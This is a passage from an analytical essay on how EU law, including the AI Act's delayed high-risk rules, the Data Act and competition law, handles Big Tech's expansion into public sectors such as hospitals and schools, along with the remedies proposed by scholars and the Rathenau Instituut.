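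*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. An article in the National Law Review warns against reading it as a broad pause, and the law firm COBALT likewise stresses that the transparency duties have applied since August. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments also add bans and ease the requirements for some businesses.

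| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as education and hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

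The Act's main protections for patients and pupils have therefore not yet taken effect, and those for medical devices may change again before they do. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for such products.

### A compliant system in a hospital

Suppose that in 2029, with the current rules in force, a public hospital buys software from a large technology firm to find tumours in scans. Such software counts as a medical device, as an article on the legal site Mondaq explains, and it will normally be high-risk under the AI Act. The firm complies with the law, so it tells the hospital how accurate the software is and for which patients it works less well. The system keeps logs, and a radiologist can overrule it. These protections are important, and the hospital could hardly obtain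 them by testing the product itself.

The hospital can complete this process without finding out who gains from the purchase. The firm may have trained the software on the hospital's own scans. The Act requires suitable training data, but it does not require the firm to pay those who supplied the data or give them a discount. If the software saves the radiologists an hour a day, the firm can raise its price to capture most of the saving.

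The firm also decides what the software will do next. It may add a feature for lung cancer before one for a rarer disease, because more hospitals will pay for it. It may also stop supporting older scanners, so that hospitals have to replace them sooner than planned. The Act's rules on human oversight limit the firm's influence by keeping a doctor in charge of each diagnosis. Radiologists can therefore reject any result, but they have no say in which diseases the firm works on.

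The hospital could also find it difficult to leave the firm. After five years it has thousands of scans with notes in the firm's format, and its younger radiologists have never worked without the software. The AI Act does not require the firm to help a competitor read those notes, or the hospital to plan for a change of supplier. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many of the listed high-risk systems, but this duty does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the duty applies, the assessment concerns harm to the people affected and need not consider what the hospital would do if the firm doubled its price.

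Other critics of the Act raise different problems, and fixing those would not close these gaps. *AI Robotics in Healthcare* argues that the Act and the device rules leave many risks to patients' safety unaddressed, which is a reason for better safety rules. Ebers (2024) recommends weighing a system's benefits against its risks and basing the high-risk categories on evidence. A regulator who followed this advice might conclude that the tumour software saves many lives and should be easier to sell, but would not have examined how the firm and the hospital divide the gains.

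One can object that this is too much to expect of a safety law. Car safety rules do not settle who profits from cars or whether a town depends on them, and few people fault the rules for that. This is a good defence of the AI Act on its own terms, but a weaker one of the EU's strategy as a whole, because the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA also leave most of the gap unfilled. The hospital could still raise price, ownership and exit when it negotiates the contract, but it has to think of doing so and have the bargaining power to insist.

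## What should protect public sectors instead

According to IViR's summary, Sharon and Gellert's paper diagnoses the problem but proposes no specific remedy. It comes closest in calling for health and education to be protected from market and digital logics. Stevens and colleagues add only that the protection should cover each sphere's own values, goods, expertise and ends. A legislator could do little with this, because it does not specify what a firm must do or stop doing.

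Sharon was more specific in the 2022 interview with Riemens, a year before the paper appeared. She asked for stricter rules that "lay down conditions" for firms entering public sectors, but did not list the conditions. She thought platforms could be helpful if the public stayed in control of their role. She also called for "digitalization without marketization", and pointed to non-commercial digital projects as an inspiration. This slogan does not fully fit her theory. If digitalization can itself change what a school does, as the 2024 editorial argues, then using software from a non-profit supplier removes only marketization as a cause of change.

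### Charges and conditions

Kraaijeveld and Sharon made the most concrete proposals in 2025. Citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, they suggest that governments charge firms for access to public datasets, specify reduced prices for the resulting services, or set other conditions for working together. ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* similarly describes licensing fees or levies on companies that profit from large-scale analysis of health data.

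A levy on earnings would rise with what a company earns, unlike the cost-based fees of the EHDS. In the earlier example, where a company earned €50 million from hospital scans, a 1% levy would bring in €500,000, but it would bring in nothing if the product failed. Hospitals would also still have to pay for the product, and a company with few competitors could add the levy to its price. A discount agreed in advance would protect hospitals better against this, though it is worth nothing to a hospital that does not want the product.

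EU law may be moving this way. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let public bodies charge very large companies, particularly gatekeepers, more than others for reusing public-sector data. But the EHDS has its own fee rules, so this change alone would not give hospitals a share of what companies earn from health records.

Kraaijeveld and Sharon justify intervention with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which a government may restrict someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others. They compare the problem with vaccination, where one person's choice affects everyone else's health. If a firm's activities pose unacceptable risks to public health, the government has a reason to intervene, although it must consider the benefits to patients.

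The comparison probably makes Kraaijeveld and Sharon's case look weaker than it is. A company's freedom to choose its contract terms deserves less protection than a person's freedom to refuse an injection, and a health service that insists on a discount is only bargaining. The harm principle matters more for stronger measures, such as keeping a firm out altogether. Whether it justifies those measures depends largely on which risks count as unacceptable, and they give no test for that.

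### Competition law with wider aims

Other scholars look to competition law. *Can the ubiquitous power of big tech be curbed using competition law?*, an article from the EU's research information service CORDIS, describes a project coordinated by the law professor Anna Gerbrandy. Like Sharon, Gerbrandy observes that the firms' power now reaches beyond markets into social, political and personal life. She asks whether competition law can counter the effects of that power on society as well as on the economy.

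In health care, this could mean that an authority takes account of EU health policy when it decides whether a dominant firm has abused its position. It would consider the quality of care, patients' autonomy and solidarity alongside prices, efficiency and open markets. EU law already forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair prices or terms on their customers, and the word "unfair" leaves room for judgement. Suppose a dominant supplier of record systems requires hospitals to let it train its own products on their scans without giving them anything in return. An authority could treat that term itself as an abuse, even if it harmed no competitor.

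The EU's Court of Justice took a step in this direction in July 2023. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it ruled that competition authorities may consider whether a firm complies with the GDPR when they examine an abuse of dominance. But the GDPR is a set of binding rules, whereas solidarity is much vaguer, so an authority that applied it would have to decide for itself what a health service ought to value.

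This remedy also reaches only dominant firms. Marjolein Lanzing's article in the special issue treats the data analysis company Palantir as a particularly pernicious case of expansion into health. Palantir does not need to dominate any market to influence how a hospital plans its beds. Competition cases also tend to take years, and by the time an authority decides one, a school may have arranged all its teaching around the product in question.

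### Public and European alternatives

The Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology and society, thinks curbing the firms' power is not enough and that governments must also make room for other suppliers. The first part of its three-part study, *Achter de macht van big tech* ("Behind the power of big tech") (Van Eeden, Karstens and colleagues, 2025), explains how the firms became so strong. Large platforms attract more users because they are large. The firms also have unusual amounts of money, computing power, data and expertise, and they buy competitors and expand into other parts of the supply chain.

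The report divides digital technology into seven layers, from raw materials and chips up to data and AI. Amazon is among the leading firms in four of them, and Microsoft and Alphabet in three each, while European companies are much less visible. Van Eeden and colleagues think this concentration is unlikely to shrink without intervention. Expertise is only one of the resources they list, so their explanation does not depend on a separate digital sphere.

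The third part, Rathenau Instituut's *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* (2025), describes how politicians and public bodies can use purchasing and policy to help other suppliers grow. DNB, the Dutch central bank, similarly advises public buyers to include digital autonomy in their award criteria and to buy jointly. It also advises businesses and institutions to develop and test plans for leaving a supplier. A tested exit plan would have helped the hospital with five years of scans in one firm's format, and hospitals can write one without a new EU law.

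Some organisations have begun to switch. In 2025 the International Criminal Court chose Open Desk, a European open-source package, over Microsoft 365. Brussels Signal's *Dutch Government moves cloud services to EU provider from US tech firms* (2026) reports that the Dutch government is adopting the German cloud provider STACKIT. Techzine's *Dutch universities form committee for digital autonomy* reports that Dutch universities are testing the open-source system Nextcloud.

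These moves mostly concern storage and office software, which are probably easier to replace than specialised medical products. A hospital can keep its files with a German company and still need an American one to analyse its scans. *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* notes that owners outside the EU hold the vast majority of the computing power in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

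In June 2026 the European Commission presented a Tech Sovereignty Package of investments in AI, chips, cloud infrastructure and open-source software. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* calls it a step in the right direction but predicts that it will fall short unless the EU works equally hard against market concentration. The Rathenau Instituut warns against the opposite mistake of restraining the big firms without building alternatives. Both warnings are sensible, because a hospital can switch to a European supplier only if it is able to leave its current one and the alternative exists.

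### Would a European supplier be any better?

STACKIT belongs to the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. If a search company's influence over schools is suspect because the company is not a school, a retailer's influence over a government's computing is at least open to question. The special issue contains closer examples. IDEMIA, a French security company, built a private identification system that Colombia's civil registry uses. Kerssens and Van Dijck use Bingel, a learning app from the Finnish company Sanoma, to show how classroom software brings local schooling into a transnational market. Under Sharon's theory, converting an advantage in one sector into influence over another is no fairer when the firm is European.

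The Rathenau Instituut accepts part of this. Its *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie* (2026) warns that a European big tech company could also weaken public control, and concludes that a resilient digital infrastructure needs several full alternatives. A European supplier still has one clear advantage for a public service, because a foreign government would find it harder to order it to cut the service off. That reduces one kind of dependency, but it does not affect who gains from a hospital's data or who decides how a teacher teaches.

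Public suppliers answer to voters, at least indirectly, which removes one of the objections to Big Tech. But they can still bring the technology sector's ways of working into public sectors. The Dutch health ministry, for example, was in charge of the contact-tracing app that Siffels and Sharon found to be a solution looking for a problem. In two case studies of digital welfare in the special issue, Oldenhof, Kersing and van Zoonen found that legal, ethical and quality procedures had not kept up with digitalization, and that sphere transgressions made vulnerable citizens worse off in this "institutional void". Changing the supplier would not bring those procedures up to date.

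The evidence therefore supports both explanations of the harm, but for different risks. Market power explains most of the dependency and much of the unequal split of value, so competition law and alternative suppliers are suitable remedies for these two risks. It explains much less of the reshaping, which can happen whenever a school adopts software without asking what its teachers need. In *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?*, Linnet Taylor and her colleagues point to a third cause, governments' loosening of controls during the pandemic, and see "features of regulatory capture" in the problem. If they are right, governments could start by restoring those controls.

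### Shutting gatekeepers out of data

The remedies so far mostly allow the firms into public sectors under certain conditions. The EU has also tried keeping some of them away from certain data. The Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. Users can also have the maker send the data to another company, unless that company is a gatekeeper.

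A woman with a connected glucose monitor can use the Act to have its maker send her readings to a start-up's diabetes app, but not to Google. Google may not pay her to request the readings or accept readings she has obtained under the Act, and the start-up may not pass them on to Google. Although the Act gives gatekeepers no legal claim to the data, it does not ban them from diabetes care. The maker can still agree to share data with Google, subject to data protection law.

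The proposed regulation on financial data access would similarly open up information on savings, loans, investments, pensions and some insurance. The Commission's proposal of June 2023 did not exclude gatekeepers. By September 2025 negotiators had moved towards excluding them, with German support, but lawmakers had not agreed on a final text by the end of the year.

The technology industry sees the exclusion as a favour to the banks. It argues that customers should decide who sees data about them. Banks have held this data for decades, and a technology company with millions of users may be better placed than a start-up to compete with them, for example by showing people a cheaper mortgage. Excluding the strongest challengers seems odd if the EU wants more competition in finance.

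The banks' behaviour gives this argument some support. They complained loudly about unfair competition, since technology firms faced lighter regulation and could combine data, networks and activities in ways that banks could not. They also cited financial stability, data protection and cyber security. These may all be good reasons, but the banks stood to gain from keeping competitors out. The industry's case is weaker on power, because a gatekeeper that added people's financial data to what it already knows about them might soon be harder to challenge than any bank.

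The Data Act and the financial proposal suggest that the mismatch is not inherent to EU strategy. The Data Act treats a firm differently because of power it gained elsewhere, and the financial proposal would do so within a single sector. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for schools or hospitals. But the Data Act's preamble justifies excluding gatekeepers on market grounds, citing their "unrivalled ability" to acquire data and the benefits to smaller companies. The rule also restricts only data, so a gatekeeper that cannot demand a bank's records could still run the bank's cloud.

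The EHDS contains no such exclusion, so a gatekeeper can apply for a permit to use health records, as any other company can. Walzer's theory implies that the exclusion should apply to health rather than finance, because finance belongs largely to the market, where a successful newcomer has a fair claim to customers, while medical care should be distributed according to need. The EU has therefore shown that it can draw the kind of border Sharon and Gellert want, but it has not drawn one around health, the sector that worries them most.

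Gatekeeper status would be a crude test for entry into health care. It covers the travel site Booking.com but not Palantir. A rule for hospitals would work better if it depended on a firm's role there, such as whether it owns the models it trains or can change a product without the doctors' agreement.

### Who speaks for a sector

To protect a sector's values, someone has to say what they are. Sharon and her colleagues usually look to people with medical or teaching expertise and to publicly accountable bodies, but these groups can disagree. *Who holds the power?* (Kundu, 2026) points out that overall control under the EHDS lies with the health data access bodies, whose priorities may differ from patients'. Kundu recommends consulting a wider range of people when those bodies prepare datasets.

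Kundu also gives an example that offers a reason to doubt whether medicine should be trusted to define its own values. Software for diagnosing heart disease often misses symptoms that are more common in women, because its developers used medical data that was already biased toward men's symptoms. A technology firm that corrected this bias would be changing medicine from outside, and patients would be better off.

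Public sectors can also influence technology companies, as in Ortolani's example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Online dispute resolution lets technology companies do some of the work of courts, a fairly clear transgression into law, but Ortolani regards the Board as a "counter-transgression" by the law. Its members include former judges and law professors, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

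Facebook's Oversight Board shows that a sector can export its values to a tech company, but the two sides have unequal power. Facebook wrote the Board's charter, funds it and may reject its wider recommendations. A school that has built its lessons around Google's software has much less control over Google than Facebook has over the Board. Exporting values in this way, or counter-transgression, is therefore a poor substitute for regulation, but it suggests a useful condition for entering a sector. A firm that wants to work in hospitals, for example, could be required to give doctors binding powers over some of its decisions.

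The medical researchers who made do with Apple's ResearchKit had less formal power. Stevens interviewed them in the Netherlands and the United States, and calls their workarounds "tactics", the French theorist Michel de Certeau's word for the ways people use a system they do not control for their own purposes. She argues that these tactics help identify what researchers need, which would be useful to a health ministry deciding what to build or buy.

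Her findings make it harder to describe medicine as a passive victim, but they do not show that it can protect itself. People who use ResearchKit have already accepted Apple as a partner, and researchers who rejected it might give a different account. A tactic also works only while the software allows it. If Apple removed a function that a study relied on, the researchers could complain or start again with something else.

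### The cost of keeping firms out

The same interviews suggest that an outright ban would have drawbacks. Some researchers evidently find Apple's software useful enough to work around its limits, and without it they would need another way to run studies on people's phones. The woman with the glucose monitor might also prefer Google's app to the start-up's. Van Eeden and colleagues acknowledge that the big firms have created a great deal of value for society over the past few decades.

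Nobody seems to know how these benefits compare with the harms. In a study of Big Tech for the Dutch education ministry, Dialogic (2026) reports that many of the sectors under the ministry lack a clear picture of their dependencies, the specific risks or how the harms compare with the benefits. This leaves untested both the industry's claim that excluding Big Tech would hurt pupils and its critics' claim that it would protect them.

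The uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that public bodies can reverse. A school that insists on a short contract and a tested exit plan loses little if its supplier turns out to be excellent. If a ministry bans the supplier, it has to know that something else will do the job. A ban may be realistic for file storage, where alternatives exist, but less so for a medical study that depends on the phones its patients already carry.
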